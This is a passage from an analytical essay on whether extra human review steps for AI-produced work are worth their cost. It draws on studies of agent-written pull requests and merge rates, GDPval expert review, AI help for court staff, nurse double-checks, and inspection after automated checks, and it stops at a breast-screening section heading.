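Companies that sell software for managing programmers' work have published similar results. LinearB analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that those opened by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as others, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. One explanation is that often nobody is clearly responsible for getting an agent's change reviewed. The queueing formula assumes that reviewers take drafts in order, but they can choose what to review next and may leave a pull request that nobody asks them about.

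Faros AI followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high use of AI. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that the time to first review and the average review time both roughly doubled, while the median review time rose by 441.5%. If those figures are right, the typical review slowed far more than the average suggests. But the teams may have changed in other ways over the same period, and both companies have an interest in showing that review is a problem.

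CloudBees' *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026) reports a survey of 450 European IT leaders, 34% of whom said that each hour saved in writing code added at least an hour of reviewing, testing or fixing. Only 38% included developers' review time when budgeting for AI, while 83% included software licences. The survey collected opinions rather than measured times, and CloudBees sells software delivery tools.

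### From written code to released software

If review limits output, AI should increase the amount of code written more than the amount released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combined with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Many developers who seem not to use AI now use it privately, and a comparison group from a year earlier includes fewer of these hidden users.

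After developers began using agents that work alongside them in real time, they wrote 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but made only 20% more releases. Most of the drop from 741% to 20% happens before anyone opens a pull request, so reviewers can hardly be responsible for that part. Perhaps the agents write longer code for the same change, or developers throw much of it away. The drop from 65% to 20% happens between opening a pull request and releasing the software. That period includes review, but also testing, packaging and the decision to publish a new version, and these estimates don't separate the effect of review from the others.

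The study's most often quoted figures are a 180% increase in commits (saved sets of changes) and a 30% increase in releases, but they cover slightly different sets of tools. The 180% includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% increase in releases.

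Demirer and colleagues describe the shrinkage with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and the human effort at the next stage. An elasticity that low means that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. If both have equal weight, the output of a stage is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort available, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of arriving work would raise it by only 26% unless people put in more effort or that effort became more productive. (The equal weights are for illustration, and the researchers' own model chains several such stages together.)

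### When an expert reviews every output

Outside software, the clearest example is GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI models on tasks from professional jobs. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the model's time. The GDPval paper, as Lijo recounts, estimated that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert reviewed each output and redid the ones that failed.

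Lijo calculates that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output had been acceptable, so reviewing an output took about 28% as long as doing the task by hand. The two ends of the range, 1.12 and 1.39, fit two ways of handling a failed draft. If the expert accepts 38.5% of drafts and does the remaining tasks by hand, the average task takes 28% + 61.5%, or about 89% of the original time, a speedup of 1.12. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable, each task needs 2.6 reviews on average and takes 72% of the original time, a speedup of 1.39.

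These results are from 2025, and newer models have overtaken the one tested, so the share of acceptable drafts is surely higher now. If 80% were acceptable, an expert who redoes the failures by hand would work about 2.1 times faster. But even with perfect drafts, the speedup could not exceed 3.6 times unless the expert reviewed faster or stopped reviewing every draft. A second review of the same length would lower that limit to 1.8. The calculation leaves out queue time, so turnaround could improve by even less.

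### Making the reviewer faster

An organisation can also keep the same number of human review steps and give the reviewer better tools. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, so there is often nobody to point out mistakes in the claim. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a case file averages 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements.

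The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the court should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, though 6 had defects serious enough for rejection.

The researchers' AI assistant states whether a case meets each requirement and cites the passages in the file that support its answer. It doesn't draft anything, so the experiment tests how AI helps a human reviewer, not how a human reviews an AI draft. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case.

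Students with the assistant took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. The time savings were largest, at around 30% or more, when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. Students already knew where to look for a signed contract or statement, so checking whether the file contained one was only 7% quicker, a difference that could be due to chance.

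The assistant improved accuracy partly by reducing false alarms. For the defects that should block a judgment, students with the assistant wrongly rejected 9% of valid cases, compared with 18% for students without it. They also correctly rejected 82% of invalid cases, compared with 73%, but there were only 11 invalid cases, so the difference is a single case. Fewer false alarms would save more time in practice, since a wrongly rejected request may come back for another review.

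Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, although some accepted its wrong judgments on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that court staff are more experienced than the students and have less time per case. The unaided students also worked from an explicit checklist, which the court does not use in that form, so the assistant may have been compared with stronger reviewers than it would be in the courthouse.

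In a busy queue, a 25.9% cut in review time can shorten turnaround by much more than that. A reviewer who could finish 10 cases a day can now finish 13.5. If 9 arrive each day, the average time a case spends waiting and under review falls from one day to 0.22 days, a reduction of 78%. The court would get this benefit only if its staffing and caseload stayed the same. Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases, and if arrivals rose to 12.5 a day, the average would return to one day.

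Something similar may have happened in software. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people, 82% had used AI to help them review, but those who used it more did not find reviewing any easier. Interviews suggested that a growing number of pull requests may have led people to adopt AI for review, so the tools could have saved time without making the job feel easier.

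## What does a high or rising approval rate mean?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. They reached the target in the tenth month. The company's records on 802 developers, which He and colleagues studied, cover January 2024 to April 2026 and also show what happened to review.

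| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
| With only silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an AI check | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the fall in human review came from reviews with comments. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments. A reviewer may read a sound change carefully and have no comments, but reviewers with twice the load probably did not read everything as closely as before.

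The merge rate fell by six points, which the researchers call essentially flat. More lenient reviewers should approve more of the same drafts, so a flat or falling rate suggests that the drafts changed too. Perhaps more of them were defective, or developers opened and abandoned more experiments because AI had made them easier to produce. We can't tell which from the merge rate.

AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge or closure than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and the labeled ones may have involved harder work, so AI authorship may not have caused the delay.

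The company merged changes faster overall in 2026, mostly because it gave fewer of them a substantive review. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that threshold fell afterward. For merged pull requests that got a substantive review, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

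### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly over the period. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that 10% of pull requests are defective, that a substantive review has a 50% chance of catching a defective one, and that nothing else catches any. When substantive reviews fall from 39% to 21% of pull requests, the number of defective ones that get through rises from about 80 to about 90 per 1,000. If the company reverts one in ten of those, the revert rate rises from about 8 to about 9 per 1,000, a change that ordinary monthly variation could hide.

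Teams also repair many faults without reverting anything. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Without issue-tracker data, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also sorted pull requests largely by title, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do. They found that in the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. That check misses faults that surface later or that a colleague fixes.

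In the study, AI-authored pull requests were about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that developers seldom labelled a revert as AI-authored. The figure does not measure how often they had to undo AI-authored work.

Tracing each bug back to the change that introduced it is more direct. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) did this for 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests and as many human-written ones from the same Python projects and periods. Agent-written changes introduced bugs slightly less often, but the difference was negligible and was statistically significant in only one of four periods. This method, too, finds only bugs that someone has noticed and fixed. The study also did not match the two groups by task, and the agents' most common task was documentation, which rarely causes bugs.

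### Merge rates in open-source projects

AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents, is the source of many published approval rates. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests that agents opened between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025, in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot, 53.8% for Devin and 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex raises the overall rate because it opened about two-thirds of the pull requests. The other four agents together had a merge rate of about 51%.

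All of these agents have since changed a great deal, so the figures are useful mainly for showing what a merge rate measures. One problem is that the person who approves the work may be the person who ordered it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the account that opened the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent-written cases, compared with 57.6% of human-written ones. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, whereas Copilot and Devin have accounts of their own. A developer who asks Codex for a change, likes it and merges it adds to Codex's merge rate, possibly without anyone else having looked. (Some of these developers will have had a colleague's approval first.)

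Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent-written pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Only 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because they did not pass tests or a reviewer said the code did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or superseded, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

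These proportions differ enough between agents to change the comparison. In the researchers' larger sample, projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But in the hand-read samples, 24% of Devin's rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying each agent's rejection rate by its share of clear failures suggests that about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's were clear failures. If every unexplained rejection was also a failure, the rates would be about 25% and 24%. So the 17-point gap in rejections may reflect little or no difference in how often the code was bad, although the hand-read samples are small and merged code can be bad too.

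The choice of projects also affects the approval rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated how often a typical project would merge each agent's work, using closed pull requests from Python projects up to 20 November 2025.

| Agent | Raw merge rate | Estimated rate in a typical project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 91% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 55% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 70% | 59.6% |
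| Devin | 38% | 43.0% |

Codex leads on the raw figures and Claude Code on the adjusted ones, although the adjusted difference could be due to chance. The researchers also split each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and found no significant change in the merge rate from one to the next.

### Comparing work within the same projects

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of the agent-written pull requests they took from AIDev. In the projects for which they also had human-written pull requests, 28.9% of agent-written work and 34.5% of human-written work had no recorded review. The 61% combines these projects with others for which they had no human-written work to compare, and where about 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. It therefore doesn't show that people review AI's work less often than one another's.

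In the shared projects, agents' work was reviewed slightly more often than people's, but only because AI reviewers looked at more of it. People took part in 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. But about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

Pooling data from different projects can reverse a comparison of approval rates. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of human-written pull requests and 91% of agent-written ones, while a strict project merges 65% and 61%. If people send half their pull requests to each project, their overall merge rate is 80%. If agents send 90% of theirs to the lenient project, their overall rate is 88%, even though their rate is four points lower than people's in each project.

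*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that configure servers, networks and access rights. Pull requests in which only traces in the commits revealed an agent's involvement had a merge rate of 87.4%, compared with 78.9% for human-written ones. Within the same project, however, their merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than for human-written ones. Pull requests that openly named an agent had a merge rate 8.4 percentage points lower than human-written ones for the same kind of change in the same project. Reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an agent had written the code, or developers may have disclosed agents more often when the agents had done most of the work.

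Projects differ in speed too. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long AIDev's agent-written pull requests took to resolve, even after adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and other visible features. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes leaves little time for a second person to read the code, though a developer may have read it before opening the pull request.

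### Unreviewed work has become less common

The AIDev figures come from the first months in which coding agents were widely used, and practice has changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* follows 2,860 open-source projects up to February 2026. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, while the share for human-written pull requests stayed near 14%. The change extended beyond a few large projects. Among projects with agent-written work, the share that merged all of it unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge agent-written work also rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

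Late adopters of agents may be stricter than early ones, so the trend does not prove that individual teams became more careful. In other research that the paper cites, the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The trend also ran the opposite way at the company that He and colleagues studied, but reviewers there had a public target for merged work and twice their previous workload. An open-source maintainer can leave an unwanted pull request unmerged without missing a target.

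How independent the reviews were depends on how one counts the developer who asked the agent for the change. The paper gives these averages across projects for merged pull requests:

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

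(The figures for "nobody" are higher than the recent ones above because they cover the whole period and give small projects the same weight as large ones.)

For agent-written work, "the author" here means the developer who invoked the agent. If the agent counts only as that developer's tool, independent review covers the last two rows, or 25.4% of agent-written work and 48.0% of human-written work. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and the agent-written figure rises to 65.5%. On the same data, agent-written work therefore gets less independent review than human-written work under the first definition and more under the second.

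Both views are reasonable, and California's police-report law and GitHub's approval rule for Copilot reflect opposite ones. A developer who did not write the code can spot a slip in it, but one who misunderstood the task will probably approve code that repeats the misunderstanding. The 25.4% figure is the better one for errors caused by such a misunderstanding.

### Why more comments can go with fewer merges

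Yoshioka and colleagues also examined which features of a pull request are associated with merging, using AIDev's agent-written pull requests and 6,618 human-written ones. Each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human-written pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agent-written ones. (Odds are the chance of merging divided by the chance of not merging.) If the chance of merging started at 71.5%, ten more comments would correspond to a chance of about 77% for a human-written pull request and 65% for an agent-written one.

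Pull requests with more comments can merge less often even when review makes an agent's work more likely to succeed. Suppose reviewers leave one comment on each easy change and merge 90% of them. They leave six on each change with problems and merge 50%, but would have merged only 20% without the discussion.

Yoshioka and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that heavy review activity reflects how much correction an agent's work needs. Duma and colleagues' count of instructions to agents supports this, since many comments on agent-written work are requests to fix something. Risky subject matter could have the same effect. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review, drew more discussion and merged less often than their other work. The gap in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests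 was 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for people. Reviewers may distrust agents on security, or agents may be worse at it, but in either case the content of the change affects both the amount of discussion and the outcome.

Timing may matter as much as problems in the pull request. A pull request stops collecting review comments once someone merges it, and more than half of the merged agent-written ones were merged within six minutes. An agent's pull request with comments is therefore one that nobody merged immediately. This applies less to human-written work, which, according to Russo, was only about a third as likely to merge within two minutes without a recorded review or comment. That difference could make the association between comments and merging have opposite signs for agents and people, even if review had the same effect on both. Yoshioka and colleagues also counted open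 pull requests as unmerged, so a change still under active discussion counted as a failure.

The mix of agents and projects is another possible cause. Codex's pull requests tend to be merged quickly with little discussion, while Devin's attract more comments and are merged less often. When the researchers analysed Codex separately, pull requests with more interaction between submitter and reviewer were merged more often. Reviewers on strict projects may also comment more and merge less. The analysis used general features of each project instead of comparing pull requests within the same project.

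In the same dataset, Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review had the strongest positive correlation with merging. This may not contradict the main result, because a first review shows that someone is interested in the change, while a tenth comment may show that something is wrong with it. Reviewers also choose what to review, so they may pick changes that already look promising.

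The same choice complicates a comparison in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026). Among pull requests whose reviewers left comments but no formal verdict, 68.4% were merged when all the reviewers were human and 45.2% when all were AI. The paper suggests that human involvement substantially improves the outcome. But an AI reviewer can comment automatically on every pull request, so the AI-only group may consist largely of pull requests that no person cared enough to look at. Adding a human review step to those would not necessarily raise their merge rate to 68.4%.

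## Does a second person catch what the first one missed?

Most experiments that varied the number of human checkers involved no AI. Participants inspected colleagues' code, gave medicines or searched images for faults. In one experiment, they checked circuit boards after a robot had checked them.

### One, two or four code reviewers

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, randomised 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies, where a team was writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Each unit of about 300 lines went to one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some units had a second session with different reviewers. For some of these, the code's author had to repair the defects from the first session before the second began. For the others, both groups inspected the same unrepaired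 code.

Reviewers first read the code alone, then met to agree on a list of defects. They read without checklists or special roles, so everyone was looking for the same things.

| Change | Defects found | Working days from request to meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers instead of one | More | No difference |
| Four reviewers instead of two | No difference | No difference |
| A second pair of reviewers, without repair in between | No difference | No difference |
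| Repair between two sessions with two reviewers each | No difference over the same period | About 20 instead of 10 |

The second reviewer helped even though the timing favoured the single reviewers. The researchers dropped single-reviewer inspections early because of their very poor results, and inspections in the first three months found a median of 18 defects per thousand lines, compared with 10 later. But there were only seven single-reviewer inspections, and the researchers accepted differences at 90% confidence instead of the usual 95%.

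The evidence that the third and fourth reviewers added nothing is weaker. A typical inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, or three to four in a 300-line unit. To estimate how small a difference their experiment could detect, the researchers ran a simulation that assumed the code contained at least 53 defects per thousand lines. Unless the inspections missed most of the defects, the experiment was less sensitive than the simulation suggested and could have overlooked a moderate gain. Total working time, however, clearly rose with the number of reviewers.

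Duplicated work doesn't seem to explain the result, because reviewers rarely reported the same defect and the median overlap was zero. Low overlap is not very surprising when each reviewer finds only a small share of the defects. If two reviewers each independently find 20%, together they find 36%, but both find only 4%, which in a small unit usually means they have no defects in common.

Porter and colleagues suspect that some real defects were lost in the meetings, where teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues that members had raised on their own. Only 13% of the issues from individual reading turned out to be real, so the meetings had many false ones to discard. But a reviewer who is alone in noticing a difficult defect can easily be overruled, as in the earlier calculation for majority voting.

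The inspections with a repair in between most closely resemble two review steps in sequence. Only four of them had two reviewers per session, so the doubling in time is a rough figure. The developers' explanation is plausible, though. They normally made repairs when work was slow, but now they had to schedule them so that the second session could start. The second session therefore had to wait for the author as well as the reviewers.

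### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives away part of the answer, for example by naming the drug and asking a colleague to confirm it. The second nurse may then see what they expect and miss an error.

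In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Another researcher, who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked, compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Except for wrong timing, any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error.

| Hospital rule | What the nurses did | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
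|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | Double-checked | 3,332 | 72 |
| Double check required | Checked incompletely or not at all | 231 | 71 |
| Double check optional | Double-checked | 416 | 29 |
| Double check optional | Did not double-check | 1,161 | 37 |

Where the hospital required a double check, doing one made no detectable difference to errors. But the group without a check was small, and after adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly when a dose looked simple.

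Where double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for double-checked doses after adjustment. Only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check if they had less than two years' experience or weren't multitasking. A nurse who asks for a check probably has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows where to look. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and nurses may both double-check more and make fewer errors when they are less busy.

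Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year. If the optional checks caused the whole difference of eight errors per 100 doses, each error avoided took about 80 minutes of the second nurse's time. The required checks may have had no benefit.

Other studies are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covers 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. Two of those three compared errors with and without double checks. In one, at a Finnish hospital, double-checked doses had 56% lower odds of an error. In the other, a simulation, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug, and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a single or a double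 check.

With a single check, 9% of the pairs noticed the wrong dose and 54% the wrong drug, compared with 33% and 100% with a double check. These differences are large but uncertain because there were few pairs. The two groups also handled different medicines, a sedative and insulin, and nurses may be more careful with insulin under either rule. In this experiment, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones.

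The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. Recorded errors were 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. A time study on a geriatric ward estimated that single checking would save 17 nurse-hours per 1,000 doses, which comes to about 20 hours for each recorded error avoided. The real figure could well be lower, because the trial relied partly on staff to report errors and must have missed some. (The observers in Sydney counted more than 200 times as many errors per dose, presumably because they watched the nurses directly, used a broad definition and saw more complicated medicines.)

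In a trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in medical records. Koyama and colleagues note that this probably made double checking look better than it was. Even so, the difference in errors between the groups was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many injections.

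In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. The Sydney data cannot refute this defence, because only 43 of the 5,140 doses had an independent check. They do show that a detailed written policy was not enough to ensure independent checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists likely reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

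Staff may skip most of a double check even when they know researchers are testing them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids in hospital, participants completed a median of one of the double check's seven items. The item they checked most often was the dose, which 48% checked.

Surveys are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year as units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than units that double-checked all drugs. If the checks explained the difference, units with no second check should have reported the most errors. Perhaps some units report their errors more diligently than others.

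### Social loafing

A second checker can also change how hard the first one works. *Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites experiments in which people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope when others were doing it too. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well and when everyone does the same job. All of this can apply to a second approval on an AI draft. But people sometimes work harder in a team, because they may try to outdo a colleague or make up for a weak one.

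*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who shared the job with a partner. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant and could cross-check the system's decisions. Those who had a partner and did not expect individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs did no better than individuals even when a failure counted as found if either partner caught it.

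A 25% drop in what each person finds would not normally cancel the benefit of adding a second person. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures, two people who each find 45% should together find about 70%, provided their misses are independent. Under that assumption, pairs would gain nothing only if people working alone found about 89% of failures or more. If they found fewer, the partners probably missed many of the same failures, though the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

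Two older aviation experiments, which Cymek also describes, found that two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. Those researchers suspected loafing but did not measure effort.

### When the second checker sees the first result

In paired monitoring, two people check at the same time, but most review steps happen in sequence, and the second reviewer can often see the first one's verdict. In one experiment that Cymek recounts, people checked a document for errors after someone else had already done so. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

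Cymek and Manzey found something similar in 2022, when participants checked the quality of chemicals while also doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the ratings of a very reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects, while those who could not see the ratings worked as hard as people working alone. Pairs still found more defects than individuals, whether or not the second inspector could see the ratings.

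Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants looked for the letter E in 320 blurred images that resembled mammograms, using the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time. One image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two people working independently, each finding 40%, would together find about 64%. Pairs did better than that because their members individually found slightly more than the people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. But pairs spent about twice as long on each image and raised 3.0 false alarms over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for individuals.

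In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that the researcher had scripted. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. This tested whether people who have learned to trust a colleague notice when that colleague starts missing targets.

| | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in 320 images |
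|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector, with marks visible | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. The groups did not clearly differ in the targets they found. This experiment therefore did not find social loafing, but with about 20 people in each group, it could have missed a small effect. Cymek suggests that second inspectors may loaf more when other work competes for their attention, as in the chemical task. Most people who review AI drafts at work also have other work to do.

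The pairs performed about equally well whether or not the marks were visible, but this doesn't mean that organisations can safely show reviewers the earlier verdict. The scripted partner never marked anything wrongly, so the second inspectors had no false alarms to accept or correct. They also didn't see the real first inspectors' marks, which Cymek added only when calculating the combined score. The experiment therefore shows that a second person can still find what a trusted colleague has overlooked, but not whether that person would challenge a colleague who was confidently wrong, such as an officer who had signed off a false statement in a police report.

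### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a machine. Students searched images of 320 circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected, with red marks around the faults. The researchers had again scripted the marks, so that the robot appeared to find 91 of the 96 faults. The five it missed were all in the last quarter of the boards.

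People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five faults and missed 15%, while people checking after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. Yet the two groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same area of each board and rated their own effort similarly. The researchers suggest that people who had come to rely on the robot looked at the faults without really taking them in.

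This is a problem for any organisation that uses review time to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Meta watches "Eyeball Time" for signs of careless approval, but a similar measure would have shown nothing unusual in this experiment.

Social loafing is one possible cause, and the rarity of unmarked faults is another. Searchers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a partner. People working alone came across 24 unmarked faults in every 80 boards, so they had regular practice at finding them. People working after the robot came across none in the first 240 boards and only five in the last 80. The experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from a loss of motivation, and both could affect someone who reviews the work of an accurate AI.

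The human check was still useful. If participants left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and the person together found about 94 of the 96 faults. People working alone found about 77, or 80%. Working with the robot made people less likely to spot the faults it missed, but they still caught two-thirds of them.

The experiment compared a person working after a robot with a person working alone. No group had two people checking the robot's work, so the experiment cannot show how many of the remaining faults a second person would have caught. The person working after the robot missed about 1.7 of the five faults on average, and a second person who relied on the robot in the same way might well miss the same ones.

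### What makes a second check more useful

Individual accountability has the most direct experimental support. When participants in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* expected feedback on their own performance, each found about as many failures as a person working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. In Cymek's second image experiment, the first inspectors knew a partner would see their marks and searched longer than people working alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

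Giving reviewers feedback is difficult because someone has to know which errors they missed. Airport security addresses this by inserting fake threats into X-ray images. An organisation could similarly plant errors in AI drafts, provided it removed them before release.

Keeping the second check independent seems to matter most when the first checker is usually right and the second is busy. Both were true in the chemical experiment, where hiding the first rating kept the second checker from putting in less effort. A nurse with a specific doubt may get more help by telling a colleague about it than by asking for a fresh check of everything. The colleague can still work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer.

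The evidence for giving people separate tasks is less direct. The calculation by Littlewood and colleagues favoured pairing a code reader with a tester, but it used results from people who worked alone. Porter and colleagues describe inspection methods that divide the work similarly, with each session looking for one type of defect. They say many practitioners consider this too risky because reviewers may miss defects that nobody was assigned to find. Splitting reviewers into more sessions did not by itself help at Lucent, so they expect any advantage of these methods to come from the techniques reviewers use.

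For the police report, the officer could check the whole narrative and the sergeant could compare selected passages with the footage, instead of both reading the same text.

Different expertise could also help reviewers notice different errors, but none of these experiments tested this properly. Porter and colleagues drew their reviewers from developers with similar backgrounds, few of whom had much experience with the programming language. Expertise can also hinder a check if it comes with rank. In the nursing simulation, some second nurses wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, or hurried them along, which made a possible problem easier to ignore.

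## Can AI replace one of the human checks?

Breast screening provides the best evidence on this question, because researchers have compared screening workflows with different numbers of human readings. Under double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the woman gets the all-clear if neither finds it suspicious. Doubtful images can go to a *consensus discussion*, in which two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm. The nearest thing to an escaped error is an *interval cancer*, which is diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these tumours were not visible at screening, so no reader could have caught them.

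### One reader or two, depending on the AI's score

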